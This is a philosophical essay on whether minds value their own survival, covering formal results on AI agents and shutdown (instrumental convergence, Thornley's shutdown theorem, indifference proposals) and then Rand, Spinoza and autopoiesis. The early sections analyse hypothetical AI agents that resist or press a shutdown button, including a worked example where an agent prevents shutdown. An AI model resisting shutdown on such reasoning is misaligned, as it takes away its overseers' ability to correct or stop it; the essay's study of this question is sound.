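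Thorstad replies that an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar situations may also honour them in a new one. Similarly, someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if he has never seen one, because he has learned what stealing is. Thorstad cites evidence that present systems do generalise in this way, though imperfectly. This seems a good reason to doubt that all the reward functions are equally likely. But the reply applies equally well to an agent that has learned to keep itself running, so it does not show whether an agent will accept or resist shutdown in a new situation.

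Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also begins with goals picked at random but reaches a different conclusion about survival. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He randomly assigns each world, meaning a complete way things could turn out, a number for how well it satisfies her desires. He then asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose a particular act, meaning with a probability above 1/n when she has n options.

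Gallow finds that an agent is no more likely than not to choose acts that promote its own survival. For example, in a single choice between living and dying, every set of desires that favours living has an opposite set, with every plus turned into a minus, that favours dying by the same margin. If the two sets are equally likely, so are the two choices. Gallow proves more generally that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second.

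He does find that random desires produce three biases. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. If she can choose tea, coffee or a coin toss between them, the toss is never better than the drink she likes more. She also tends to preserve her desires, as Bostrom predicted. And she tends to choose acts that will give her more choices later.

That last bias is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, so the two results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. The difference is whether staying alive leaves more choices. In the example with the rooms, shutdown is a single state with nothing beyond it. Sia's desires, though, are about whole worlds, which continue after she stops. Suppose the archivist can continue in one of three rooms, or shut down after installing one of three successors. If each of these six outcomes is equally likely to be the best, the program is as likely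 to shut down as to continue. If its operators would keep it in one locked room, continuing leads to only one outcome and shutting down to three, so it will shut down three times in four. In these cases, the program is more likely to continue than to shut down only when continuing offers more possible outcomes.

Chance complicates this further, because a long life with many choices is usually less predictable than a quick end, so two of Sia's biases work against each other. When a reader asked about such a case, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would be stronger. He also said that critics should attack his way of spreading probabilities over desires. It treats Sia's liking for one world as independent of her liking for any other, whereas a mind that wanted paperclips would presumably like a world with a million of them about as much as a world with a million and one. Gallow answers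 that anyone who objects should propose a better distribution. Until someone does, Turner and colleagues' model seems closer to a mind that faces a plain off switch, and Gallow's to a mind that can arrange what happens after it has gone.

### Preventing or pressing the button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem that needs no assumption about which goals are common. As Thorstad presents it, an agent faces a button that would shut it down, and it can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Five of the theorem's six assumptions concern consistency and planning, for example that the agent's preferences are not circular and that it predicts its own later choices when it decides what to do now. The sixth is that the agent does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result. Given these assumptions,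 the agent will reliably try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen afterward.

The archivist example illustrates both halves. Suppose the button has a 0.1 chance of going down if the archivist tries to prevent it, 0.5 if the archivist leaves it alone, and 0.9 if the archivist tries to press it.

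| Action | Library's chances if shutdown leaves it unguarded | Library's chances if shutdown brings in the better successor |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.87 | 0.905 |
| Leave | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| Press | 0.63 | 0.945 |

If the program has no successor, it does best by preventing the shutdown button from being pressed, and if it has one, it does best by pressing the button itself. Under the theorem, an agent will act on even a slight preference for staying on or for shutting down, as long as it doesn't have to give up anything it cares about. To conclude that most agents will resist shutdown, we must also assume that most of them expect to do better by staying on. That assumption brings back the questions about goals that Turner and Gallow tried to answer.

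Thorstad replies that an agent's preferences can change once someone asks it to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when Thorstad tells him to. Thorstad argues that a request can change an artificial agent's choice in two ways. First, the request can give the agent evidence. Suppose the archivist knows that its operators care about the library and would ask it to stop only if they had found a serious fault in it. Their request might lower its estimate of the library's chances under its care from 0.90 to 0.50. That is below the 0.60 it expects if it shuts down, so by Thornley's own theorem it will press the button. Second, an agent that cares about people's wishes will not be indifferent between defying a request and honouring it, even if everything afterwards is the same. Such an agent breaks the sixth assumption, so the theorem does not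 apply to it.

The first of these works only if the request gives the agent information about something it wants. A robot that cares only about chess learns little about its chess from a roboticist who is tired of it. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what we want. Thorstad grants this but thinks his opponents need a much stronger claim, that agents will ignore even an emphatic warning that they are about to cause a catastrophe. He compares this to his dog, which doesn't always obey him but will not eat him. Neither has to assume that the wish to live is special. They disagree about what else agents will care about and how much agents will learn from a request.

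### Minds that seek their own end or do not mind it

Some researchers have proposed building agents that would welcome shutdown, or at least not object to it. These proposals help to test whether such minds are coherent, which is a separate question from whether they would be safe. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest an agent with negative rewards, which would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of making itself ever more intelligent. They admit that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way. Goldstein and Robinson, whom Thorstad lists among those working on technical answers to the shutdown problem, have proposed AI systems whose final goal is shutdown.

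A utility function for a mind that wants only to end is easy to write. It assigns 1 to every outcome in which the mind has stopped for good and 0 to every other outcome. Even this mind can need to survive for a while to reach its goal. If its operators kept a backup and would restore it, the mind would have to keep running until it had deleted the backup.

Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes a mind that places no value on its own continuation. Let U be its utility function, and let G measure how well it achieves its terminal goals. Take any two states of the world, s and s′, that are alike except that the mind is running in one and not in the other. The mind is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

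U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

The archivist meets this condition. If the library is intact in both states, or in neither, both sides of the equation are 0. But the mind that wants only its own survival also meets it, because its terminal goal is to be running, so U and G are the same for it. To exclude that mind, the definition has to stipulate that survival is not one of the goals in G.

With that repair, the definition describes a coherent mind, but one that may still resist being switched off. Mao acknowledges that an indifferent system may have instrumental reasons to survive, perhaps so consistently that it treats survival much like a terminal goal. To prevent this, Mao proposes barring "I continue to exist" from the system's reasoning about means, but concedes that a clever system might get around the constraint by thinking about "task continuity" instead.

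The constraint's scope also poses a difficulty. To see why it should make way for a better successor, the archivist has to compare how the library would fare if the archivist continued and if it stopped. If the constraint forbids this comparison, the archivist loses its reason to step aside. But an archivist that can make the comparison can also see why it should resist being stopped when there is no successor.

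Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, have trained simple agents to have a different kind of indifference. Thorstad describes their aim as an agent that has preferences only between lives of the same length. It would rather collect two coins than one in a life of five steps, but it has no preference between a life of five steps and a life of two, whatever either contains. The zero point doesn't affect such an agent's preferences, because subtracting 2 from the value of every step changes only how lives of different lengths compare, and the agent has no preferences between those.

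Thorstad objects that this neutral agent gives up too much. In his example, an agent's life lasts two steps unless it presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and has time to collect both coins. The neutral agent leaves the length of its life to chance, and would do so even if the longer life offered a thousand coins.

This agent's attitude is also stranger than ordinary indifference, because no utility function can represent it. The agent has no preference between a short life with one coin and a long life with either one coin or two, so a utility function would have to give all three lives the same utility. But the agent prefers a long life with two coins to a long life with one. It is therefore not a value-optimising mind. Its preferences are consistent, but they leave some pairs of lives unranked. The archivist, by contrast, ranks lives of different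 lengths by what each would do for the library.

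## The argument that only living things can have values

A critic may deny that a program like the archivist can value anything, including a library. Ayn Rand gave the best-known argument for a view of this kind in her lecture "The Objectivist Ethics". She combined the constitutive claim that only a living thing, which can die, can have values with the normative claim that its own life is its highest value.

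### Rand's argument

Rand (1961) began by asking why anyone needs values at all. Her answer runs roughly as follows:

1. A value is something that one acts to gain or keep.
2. So a value must be a value to someone, and that someone must face an alternative, so that acting makes a difference.
3. The fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it. Matter changes its form but cannot cease to exist, whereas an organism dies if it stops doing what keeps it alive.
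4. So only living things can have values.
5. A chain of means cannot go on forever. There must be an ultimate value, an end in itself, to which all lesser values are means.
6. Life is the only end in itself. Everything an organism's body does, from an amoeba's feeding to the circulation of human blood, serves to keep the organism alive.
7. So an organism's own life is its ultimate value. Whatever furthers that life is good for it, and whatever threatens that life is bad.

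Rand thought that plants and animals follow this standard automatically. A plant may grow out from under a rock to reach sunlight, but it cannot act to destroy itself. Human beings can, so they have to discover what their survival requires and choose to do it. She regarded ethics as the principles they need for this. She judged altruism by the same standard and condemned it as a morality of death.

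The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, points out that "value" in the first premise can mean what someone takes to be good or what really is good. If Rand meant what organisms pursue, the argument shows at most that they all pursue their own lives, and it doesn't follow that they ought to. If she meant what is good, her definition is false, because an alcoholic acts to get another drink that may be very bad for him.

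Huemer also charges Rand with begging the question. In his reconstruction, her opening premise is that things can be valuable only for particular individuals. Some of her opponents deny this, such as G. E. Moore, who thought a beautiful world would be good even if nobody existed to enjoy it. Huemer says Rand offers no argument against them. In *Is Life the Ultimate Value?*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen explains why she thought it made no sense to talk of value without anyone to value things. She believed that we must be able to trace every concept back to things we have observed, and that we learn what a value is by watching a cat chase a mouse, or the mouse run away. Talking of value without a valuer would be like talking of libraries without books.

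Moore would hardly accept that comparison, so the charge seems fair. But it doesn't weaken the constitutive claim much. We can grant Rand this premise when the question is what a mind can want, because a terminal goal always belongs to some mind. The charge matters more when she moves on to what everyone ought to want.

Huemer also doubts that values require an alternative. If you knew that a million dollars would arrive tomorrow whatever you did, the money would still be worth having. Rand could reply that nobody *acts* to gain money that is coming anyway, so it falls outside her definition of a value. But then the archivist meets her requirement, because its actions affect whether the library stands or burns. To exclude the archivist, Rand has to show that the alternative must concern the agent's own existence.

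### The indestructible robot

Rand supported this claim with a thought experiment about an "immortal, indestructible robot". The robot moves and acts, but nothing can affect, change, damage or destroy it. She thought it could have no values, because it would have nothing to gain or lose. She meant the example to show that an agent that cannot die cannot value anything.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). According to *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2015), he asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that do not affect it. Such a machine would have values even though nothing could benefit or harm it. He also asked why the robot could not read Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, find its arguments convincing and act on them.

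The archivist is already close to Nozick's machine. Suppose that nobody can switch it off or damage it. The library can still burn down, and the program still ranks a standing library above a burnt one. It no longer has an instrumental reason to defend itself, but its terminal goal is unchanged, so it still has reason to mend the roof.

Huemer thinks Rand's example persuades only because she left out the important details. He agrees that the robot has no values if it isn't conscious, but that suggests values require consciousness. If it is conscious but has no feelings, desires or moral beliefs, their absence would explain why it values nothing. He then imagines an immortal robot that loves several people, has a passion for classical music and wants philosophical knowledge. It is hard to believe that nothing could be good or bad for this robot. Rand also stipulated that nothing can change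 her robot in any respect, which would prevent it from perceiving anything. Even if an unchangeable thing can't have values, that doesn't show that an immortal one can't.

Moen argues that being destructible is neither sufficient nor necessary for having values. A robot might be able to avoid destruction by acting in certain ways and yet feel nothing, and he thinks it would then have no reason to act in those ways. An indestructible robot with human emotions might be very sad if its house burned down, so it would have a reason not to set fire to the house.

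A defender of Rand could say that pleasure and pain exist to guide living things towards survival, so an indestructible robot couldn't have them. Moen answers that this concerns what feelings are for, and doesn't show that a being with no use for them couldn't have them. He adds a case about an ordinary human patient who can pay $5 for anaesthetic before an operation. If she refuses, nurses will strap her down and the operation will be agonising, but the outcome will be the same. Her survival doesn't depend on the choice, yet she still has an obvious reason to pay.

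Rand's claim that only living things face the alternative of existing or not existing is also doubtful. Check Your Premises, the blog of the Ayn Rand Society, quotes two objections from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand*. One, credited to Nozick, is that the robot example assumes what Rand needs to prove, that nothing can harm a non-living thing. Real robots can break down because they fail to do their jobs properly, so by her reasoning they could have values. Huemer adds that a storm cloud lasts only as long as it keeps absorbing water vapour. He grants that matter is indestructible, but living bodies consist of matter too.

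The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ayn Rand* accept that robots get their functions from human beings and do not care if they come to harm, but deny that these points set robots apart from living things. A plant doesn't care what happens to it either, yet Rand counted water and sunlight among its values.

### Goals and mere effects

Harry Binswanger, a longtime associate of Rand's, answered Nozick in a 1977 letter. Nozick told him he might never get to it, but Check Your Premises has since published it. Binswanger argues that we cannot tell an action's goal from its mere effects without referring to the agent's life. Suppose that Rand's robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it goes. We would need some reason to call the piles its goal and the footprints only an effect. Binswanger compares this to an example from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A heartbeat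 circulates the blood and also makes a sound, and we call circulation its function partly because circulation benefits the organism and the sound does not.

This is a fair challenge, since an agent whose goals included everything it happened to cause would have no particular goals at all. But we can distinguish the robot's goals from its side effects in another way, by looking at what it does when something interferes. If someone scatters the stones and sweeps away the footprints, and the robot restores only the piles, then the piles are its goal. The archivist passes a test like this. It will fight a fire or step aside for a better successor, whichever keeps the library intact, but it will do nothing to preserve the warmth its computer gives off.

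Binswanger would say that the outcome still makes no difference *to* the robot. He may be right about a machine that feels nothing, but that would be because such a machine can't care about anything, and Moen's indestructible robot can.

Binswanger's test also gives an odd result for the parent who pushes her child out of the way of a truck. She is plainly trying to save her child, but doing so ends her life, so it is hard to see how the test could count the child's safety as her goal. Binswanger held that desires come from value judgments that have become automatic, so he might say that she once judged the child to be good for her life. That could explain how she came to have the desire, but the desire is still for her child to live.

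He also complains that Nozick demanded a "knock-down deductive argument", a standard he thinks no basic philosophical principle has ever met. He says Rand's case depends on how people form the concept of value, by observing organisms that must act to survive. The Atlas Society's *Robert Nozick and the Good Fight* similarly accuses Nozick of trying to break apart an integrated view of life and values. But even if people first learned what a value is by watching living things, the concept may apply more widely, just as people learned what flight is by watching birds and insects but the concept also applies to aeroplanes.

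Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen published another reply to Nozick in 1978. In Cato Unbound's *Neither Stoicist Nor Putnam-Wittgensteinian*, Rasmussen links that reply to natural teleology, the idea that living things have ends by nature, which recalls the older view that minds by nature maintain themselves. In a later article that Moen discusses, Rasmussen writes that life is a value "because of what it is", whether or not anyone chooses it. Moen replies that this is biology and doesn't tell anyone how to act. Our bodies may work to keep us alive, but it isn't always right to do what they prompt us to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that even if all our values originally came from the need to survive, we could now want other things for their own sake. Sexual desire, for example, comes from our capacity to reproduce, but Rand would agree that people may satisfy it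 without wanting children.

### From needing life to valuing it most

Even if Rand is right that only living things can have values, it doesn't follow that they should value life most. Huemer accepts that the alternative of life or death is fundamental in one sense, because a person who does not exist has no other choices to make. But this doesn't determine how anyone should make those other choices.

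The step has this form:

- Nothing can be a value for me unless X.
- So X is my ultimate value.

Although the inference may sound plausible when X is "I am alive", nobody concludes that people should value the existence of matter above everything else just because nothing could be a value for anyone without it. Rand could reply that matter is never at risk, whereas we have to act to stay alive. But people can ruin breathable air, and no human being can pursue anything for long without it. By the same inference, air would be as good a candidate as life for the ultimate value.

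Air surely matters only because we need it to live. A woman who lives for music can similarly say that her life matters only because she needs to be alive to play. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also treats life as a precondition of good things without counting it as good in itself.

Check Your Premises quotes two objections from the encyclopedia, and the second, from the philosopher Eric Mack, is of this kind. Mack argues that even if the concept of value depends on the concept of life, a person can consistently regard survival as a means to a certain kind of life, such as one devoted to God, the common good or the environment.

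Kathleen Touchstone's *On Life and Value within Objectivist Ethics* (2018) discusses a similar objection from the philosopher J. Charles King, who held that if we choose life in order to pursue other values, it is only an instrumental value. She considers the reply that someone who chooses life at every moment ends up choosing a whole life, so the whole life is the ultimate value. Touchstone objects that people who decide moment by moment live differently from people who plan over a lifetime. The reply also seems to fail for a simpler reason, because someone could choose life at every moment only for the sake of other things, just as a commuter could buy a train ticket every morning for a year only to get to work.

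Touchstone's own suggestion is that life is the ultimate value partly because it must end. She imagines two beings that face the same yearly risk of a fatal accident, r. One never ages, and the other can live for at most ten years. She calculates the expected length of a life with a maximum of T years as

Σ 1/(1 + r)ᵗ, summed from t = 1 to T

With a risk of 10 per cent, the ageless being can expect to live 10 years and the mortal one about 6.1. If the risk falls to 1 per cent, the ageless being can expect 100 years and the mortal one about 9.5. Touchstone argues, with some qualifications, that only the mortal being has a complete life that could serve as its ultimate value. The calculations show how much time each being gains from a lower risk. They do not show that either being should want that time for its own sake, because a composer who wanted only to finish a long symphony would also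 take care crossing the road.

Rand claims that a chain of means must end somewhere, but this does not show that all chains end in the same place. A person might take the bus to visit a friend and save money to see a famous painting, and want the friendship and the beauty for their own sakes. Huemer asks why there could not be two or more ends in themselves, and Rand's argument gives no reason why there couldn't.

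In the encyclopedia's account, Objectivists sometimes answer that consistently pursuing any other ultimate end would lead to death. That is not generally true. A person whose ultimate end was the happiness of the greatest number would usually need to stay alive to promote it, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom gave.

In a more careful version of the argument, Binswanger claims that there is no "spare time" in regard to life. This answers an opponent who might say that she will do enough to stay alive and spend the rest of her time on something else. Binswanger's reason is that every hour spent on other things uses energy and resources, so an activity that harms her survival more than it helps counts against her life.

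Binswanger may be right that almost everything we do has some effect on survival. Suppose the musician practises for an extra hour every evening instead of exercising, and this shortens her expected life by a month. The lost month makes the practice a mistake only if life already matters more than music, which is what he has to prove. The musician could argue in the same way that there is no spare time in regard to music, since every hour at the gym is an hour away from the piano.

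Some defenders say that by "life" Rand meant more than staying alive. She wrote of survival "qua man", meaning the kind of life proper to a rational being. This would explain why, as the encyclopedia notes, many heroes in her novels risk their lives for the things that make life worth living. Huemer objects that her argument starts from the alternative of existence or non-existence, so it can support only literal survival. If "life" means a rational and fulfilled life, he says, several of her premises become false, since most living things do not have such lives. On this richer reading, survival is also no longer the highest goal, because a shorter life could be better than a longer one.

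### The choice to live

In a later essay that Moen quotes, Rand wrote that a rational ethics will guide anyone who chooses to live, and added: "If he does not choose to live, nature will take its course." She did not say that everyone has a duty to live. Binswanger explains in his letter that the choice comes before morality, so nobody can say that a person *ought* to make it. On this view, every moral requirement has the form "You must, if", and the "if" ultimately depends on the choice to live.

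If Binswanger's reading is right, a mind that never chooses to live makes no mistake. A mind goes wrong only if it chooses life as its ultimate end and then neglects its survival. Hume could agree, because such a mind picks means that will not achieve its end.

The encyclopedia argues that Rand's account of the choice to live faces a dilemma. If we ought to choose to live, Rand started from an "ought", and her followers are mistaken that she derived one from the facts. If the choice is not a moral one, suicide can never be wrong, even when the reasons for it are cowardly or unjust, and a suicide bomber seems to be outside morality altogether. The philosopher Darryl Wright answers that the bomber's choice to die without good reason reflects a corruption in him. The encyclopedia replies that this makes the choice immoral after all, and that it overlooks the main thing wrong with the bomber,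 which is what he does to other people.

Most people also probably never make such a choice. The encyclopedia observes that we mostly live by default, because we want food, water and safety, and that children learn not to hit others long before they consider whether to go on living. Touchstone sees the choice as one people renew throughout their lives by thinking rationally. Since Rand counted rationality as a virtue, Touchstone concludes that the choice cannot come entirely before morality.

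Moen examines four attempts to show that morality can bind us even though it seems to rest on a choice. Rasmussen argues that life is valuable by its nature, so the choice is unnecessary. Allan Gotthelf, Irfan Khawaja and Nathaniel Branden each keep the choice but deny that people can escape it.

Gotthelf argues that the choice to live is neither necessary nor optional. He says we have options when some further standard rates two things about equally, as when either chocolate or vanilla ice cream would do. No standard comes before the choice to live, so he concludes that it isn't optional. Moen finds this use of "optional" too narrow, because people plainly have an option, in the ordinary sense, when they decide whether to make life or something else their ultimate goal. Gotthelf adds that a person normally still exists after choosing between options, but someone who chooses to die does not.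 But people can reject life as their *ultimate* goal without choosing to die. Moen notes that Kantians and utilitarians both seem to stay alive.

Khawaja compares the choice to live with the principle that a thing cannot both have and lack the same property at the same time. Nobody can prove the principle, but anyone who argues against it must rely on it, so anyone who reasons must accept it. He thinks life has a similar place in practical matters because the need to sustain it explains why there are practical requirements at all. Moen replies, much as before, that a person can value life without valuing it most, and that no one has shown that she contradicts herself by doing so.

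### Arguing against life while alive

Branden, who worked closely with Rand, claimed that acting and valuing things without taking life as the standard is a logical contradiction. As Rasmussen reconstructs the argument, we cannot value anything without valuing what makes valuing possible, which is life. Even someone who prefers to die would therefore accept the value of life by having a preference.

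In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), the economist Murray Rothbard made a similar claim about arguing. He held that anyone who takes part in a discussion about values is alive and affirms life by taking part. A real opponent of life, in his view, would have no business in the discussion or in remaining alive. He concluded that the preservation of one's life is an axiom that nobody can consistently dispute.

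Some statements do defeat themselves in this way. If I say aloud that I am not speaking, saying it makes it false. But if the parent says that her child's life matters more than hers, her being alive to say so does not make it false, because she values her own life and values something else more. Moen makes the same point about a hedonist, who thinks that pleasure is the ultimate value but can still love life passionately, since every pleasure requires it. So even if Branden is right that everyone who acts must value life to some extent, his argument works at most against people who value nothing.

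Staying alive to argue may not show that a person values life for its own sake. For example, a man who has decided to refuse further medical treatment may want to live until Friday to explain his decision to his family.

Suppose, though, that Rothbard has found a real inconsistency. A woman says that her life is worth nothing to her, then jumps out of the way of a bus. Her behaviour is evidence that she wants to live more than she admits. But she could become consistent either by admitting this or by no longer avoiding buses, and the inconsistency alone gives her no reason to choose one over the other, let alone to put survival above everything else. A doctor who smokes while warning patients about smoking is also inconsistent, but the warning is still true.

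### Purpose and standard

Moen's own solution is that choosing to live is rational if and only if a person has reason to expect more happiness than unhappiness. He imagines a prisoner facing execution who can choose between a lethal injection, which kills in ten minutes, and crucifixion, which takes two days. If life itself were the ultimate value, the prisoner should choose crucifixion. Moen also imagines a patient with two years to live who could gain two or three more months from a medicine that would cost 75 per cent of her salary and leave her constantly nauseated. He thinks she should refuse it if the poverty and nausea are bad enough.

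Moen keeps a place for life by using a distinction Rand drew. Happiness is the ultimate *purpose*, the thing that makes life worth living, while life is the *standard* people should use to decide what to do. People often aim at one thing for the sake of another. A jogger runs up a hill for her health, but while she runs she thinks about reaching the top. Rand believed that happiness comes from achieving what one values. If so, it would be circular for people to choose their values by asking what already made them happy, and they might do better to aim at living well.

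Moen admits that this moves the question of justification from life to happiness. He thinks the question is easier to answer about happiness, because a person has to *choose* life as her ultimate value from among other possible ones, while anyone who can feel happiness and suffering simply recognises that happiness is better.

Moen's view is more plausible than Rand's, but it makes survival much less important. On his view, life is the standard only because people who live by it tend to be happier, and he accepts that whether they are is a question for psychology. Some mountaineers would probably be less happy if they put survival first. The view also has trouble with the parent, who dies for an outcome that includes no happiness of her own. And the best standard depends on what makes a given mind happy. If the archivist could feel joy, and felt it only when the library was safe, its purpose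 would be happiness and its best standard would be the condition of the library.

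## The argument that minds by nature maintain themselves

Rand thought that people have to choose to live. An older line of thought holds that they don't need to, because a mind already keeps itself going simply by being a mind. The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza based this claim on what it is to be a thing. The philosopher Hans Jonas and some biologists based it on metabolism, and the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard has made a related claim about action.

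A soldier who falls on a grenade to save his comrades is a difficulty for every version of the argument. His comrades are safe only because his body takes the blast, so he uses his own destruction as a means. A parent who pushes her child clear of a truck is a different case, because she would succeed just as well if the truck missed her too. If minds by nature maintain themselves, it is hard to explain what the soldier's mind is doing when he chooses to fall on the grenade.

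### Spinoza on striving and suicide

Spinoza wrote his *Ethics* (1677) like a geometry textbook, proving each proposition from earlier ones. The argument about survival is in Part 3:

- *Proposition 4*: only an outside cause can destroy a thing. The definition of a thing states what it is and doesn't take that away, so if we consider the thing by itself we will find nothing in it that could destroy it.
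- *Proposition 5*: if one thing can destroy another, the two cannot exist together in the same object, because that object would then contain something able to destroy it.
- *Proposition 6*: each thing, as far as it is in itself, strives to persist in its being. It contains nothing that could destroy it, and it is opposed to everything that could.
- *Proposition 7*: this striving is the actual essence of the thing.

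When a person is conscious of the striving, Spinoza calls it desire. He adds that we judge things good because we want them, not the other way around. In Part 4 he defines virtue as the power to act from one's own nature, and concludes that people are more virtuous the better they preserve themselves. So he holds that the goal of survival is universal, constitutive and normative.

The weak point is Proposition 4. A programmer can write a program that deletes itself after a hundred years. Spinoza excludes such things in Proposition 8, where he argues that the striving has no time limit of its own. He could reply that the line of code that does the deleting is not part of the program's essence, just as a burning candle, on his view, does not use itself up but is consumed by a flame that is separate from it. This is reasonable for the candle, since the same candle can exist unlit. But if the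 archivist's programmer wrote the deletion line on the same afternoon as the lines about mending the roof, the only reason to treat it as external is that it destroys the program, which assumes Proposition 4.

Proposition 6 doesn't clearly follow either. Perhaps nothing can contain what would destroy it, but a thing might still do nothing to prevent its destruction from outside. For example, a page can't be both blank and covered in writing, but a blank page does nothing to stop someone from writing on it. And since the proposition covers stones as well as people, the striving it describes can't always be a goal in the sense of something a mind wants.

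Spinoza knew that people kill themselves, but in a note to Proposition 20 of Part 4 he writes that nobody does so from the necessity of his own nature. He describes three ways outside causes can bring it about. Someone may twist a man's hand and force him to turn his own sword on himself. A tyrant may order him to kill himself, as happened to the Roman philosopher Seneca, who obeyed to avoid a greater evil. Or hidden outside causes may disorder his imagination and body so much that he takes on a new nature, contrary to his old one.

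The man with the twisted hand is really a murder victim. Seneca's case is harder to explain this way, because although the tyrant created his situation, Seneca weighed two evils and chose between them. If the greater evil was a more painful death, he had no way to go on living, and we can't infer from his choice how much he valued life. If it was dishonour, he himself preferred avoiding it to living longer. Hidden causes probably do explain many suicides. A woman who recovers from severe depression may feel that the wish to die was never really hers, and what she wanted before and after the illness is evidence that she is right. But Spinoza infers the hidden causes from the death alone, without asking for such evidence, so no suicide could count against his view.

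Outside causes also lie behind the wish to live. Spinoza insists that a human being is always part of nature and subject to causes beyond his control. A mother's warnings can make a child afraid of traffic, and a sergeant's example can make a soldier ready to die for his unit. To call only the sergeant's influence foreign, we need a test of what belongs to a person's nature other than whether it keeps him alive. Without such a test, Spinoza's account explains some suicides but attributes the rest to outside causes only by definition.

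In a thesis on Spinoza, Pericas offers a more generous reading, on which self-sacrifice differs from suicide and can be free and rational. Pericas distinguishes between effects that follow immediately from a thing's nature, which always agree with the thing's own activity, and effects that follow only when outside things intervene. Covering the grenade could then express the soldier's nature, while his death also requires the grenade. This reading is consistent with Proposition 4, since an outside thing kills him, but it allows a rational mind to do something for other people that it knows will end its own existence.

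The same defence works when the archivist floods the machine room, because it is the water that wrecks the computer. Even when the archivist deletes itself, a determined Spinozist could say that the operating system removes the files. But if every death can count as externally caused, Proposition 4 rules out nothing a mind might do, and gives no reason to think that a mind must want to live.

### From metabolism to concern

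Jonas had a more definite reason for linking life with self-maintenance, and it applies to bacteria and people without applying to stones. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, set out his argument and connect it with modern cell biology. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The matter in an organism is always changing, while the organism keeps its form. If it ever became identical with one fixed stock of matter, it would be dead.
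2. A stone lasts without doing anything. An organism lasts only by continually taking in matter and transforming it, so its existence is something it has to achieve.
3. It can fail, and eventually it will.
4. Events around it are therefore good or bad for it, depending on whether they help it to continue.
5. So even the simplest organism has a point of view and a concern with its own existence, and maintaining itself is its basic purpose.

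The biology comes from Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who worked together in Santiago in the early 1970s. They called a living system *autopoietic*, or self-producing. Its network of processes makes its components, which keep the network going and mark the system off as a distinct unit. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, which holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. Weber and Varela argue that anything that produces itself in this way already affirms itself and gives its surroundings a meaning that physics alone does not. For example, sucrose becomes food when a bacterium swims towards it and digests it.

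In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who is sympathetic to this approach, pointed out a gap in it. A cell either is producing itself or has stopped, so self-production has no degrees. Suppose two cells that would die above 40 degrees are at 39, one warming and the other cooling. Both are still producing themselves, so by that standard warming is no worse for a cell than cooling. Di Paolo concluded that norms require a further capacity, which he called adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect whether it is approaching the limit of what it can survive, and acts to turn back before reaching it.

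In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) built this idea into a definition of agency. An agent must define itself as an individual, be the active source of its interactions with its environment, and regulate those interactions by its own norms. They tested these conditions on simple cases.

| Case | Defines itself as an individual | Drives the interaction | Follows a norm of its own | Acts as an agent |
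|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the process benefits the cell | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The condition about driving the interaction is hard to state exactly. A gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work, and a man who dives off a cliff falls in much the same way as a man who slips. Barandiaran and colleagues deal with this by writing S for the state of the agent and E for the state of its environment. Under a given set of conditions Q, each affects the other:

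dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

These equations are symmetrical, so they don't show which side is acting. The asymmetry comes from a third equation, which holds only for some stretch of time:

Δp = H(S)

Here p is the part of Q that the agent can change. The diver uses his muscles to move from solid ground into free fall, and then gravity pulls him down. Similarly, the soldier's body lands on the grenade whether he jumps or an explosion throws him, but he changes the conditions himself only if he jumps.

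So the soldier is the source of what he does. It is less clear that he follows a norm of his own, because Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a system whose regulation of its dealings with the environment helps to sustain it. They don't seem to require this of every act, since they allow for norms that people take over from their society and for others that belong to psychological or cultural forms of life. Such a requirement would also wrongly group his leap with the Parkinson's tremors, as something that happens in him rather than something he does, even though he picks his target and would change direction if the grenade rolled. The sensible reading is that an agent must generally sustain itself, as the soldier had done for years, but that not every act has to contribute to this.

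### Needing to continue and wanting to

Even with adaptivity added, the biological argument still infers what an organism aims at from what it has to do. *Defining Agency* argues that, whatever an organism does, there are things it *ought* to do, for itself, if it is to continue. This may be true, but the "ought" is conditional on continuing. An organism could need to continue, as the archivist does, without wanting to continue for its own sake.

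Barrett finds the literature ambiguous here. The original theory treated value as purely proscriptive, meaning that it only ruled out whatever would end the system. Purpose is central to Weber and Varela's paper, and it is hard to tell whether they have gone beyond the original framework. Barrett thinks the later work on adaptivity and agency leaves the ambiguity unresolved. The difference matters because a limit on what an organism can do and still exist is compatible with any goal that can be pursued within the limit, and also with a goal worth crossing it for. Honeybees that die when they sting cross that limit, whatever the evolutionary reason.

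Jonas himself did not think that living things simply seek more time. He wrote that if permanence were the point, life should never have started, presumably because lifeless matter lasts much longer. For him, the question was "duration of *what*?" Weber and Varela quote this remark with approval and deny that they mean survival for its own sake. But if it matters what lasts, the survival of something else can matter more to someone than their own, as the survival of his platoon could to the soldier.

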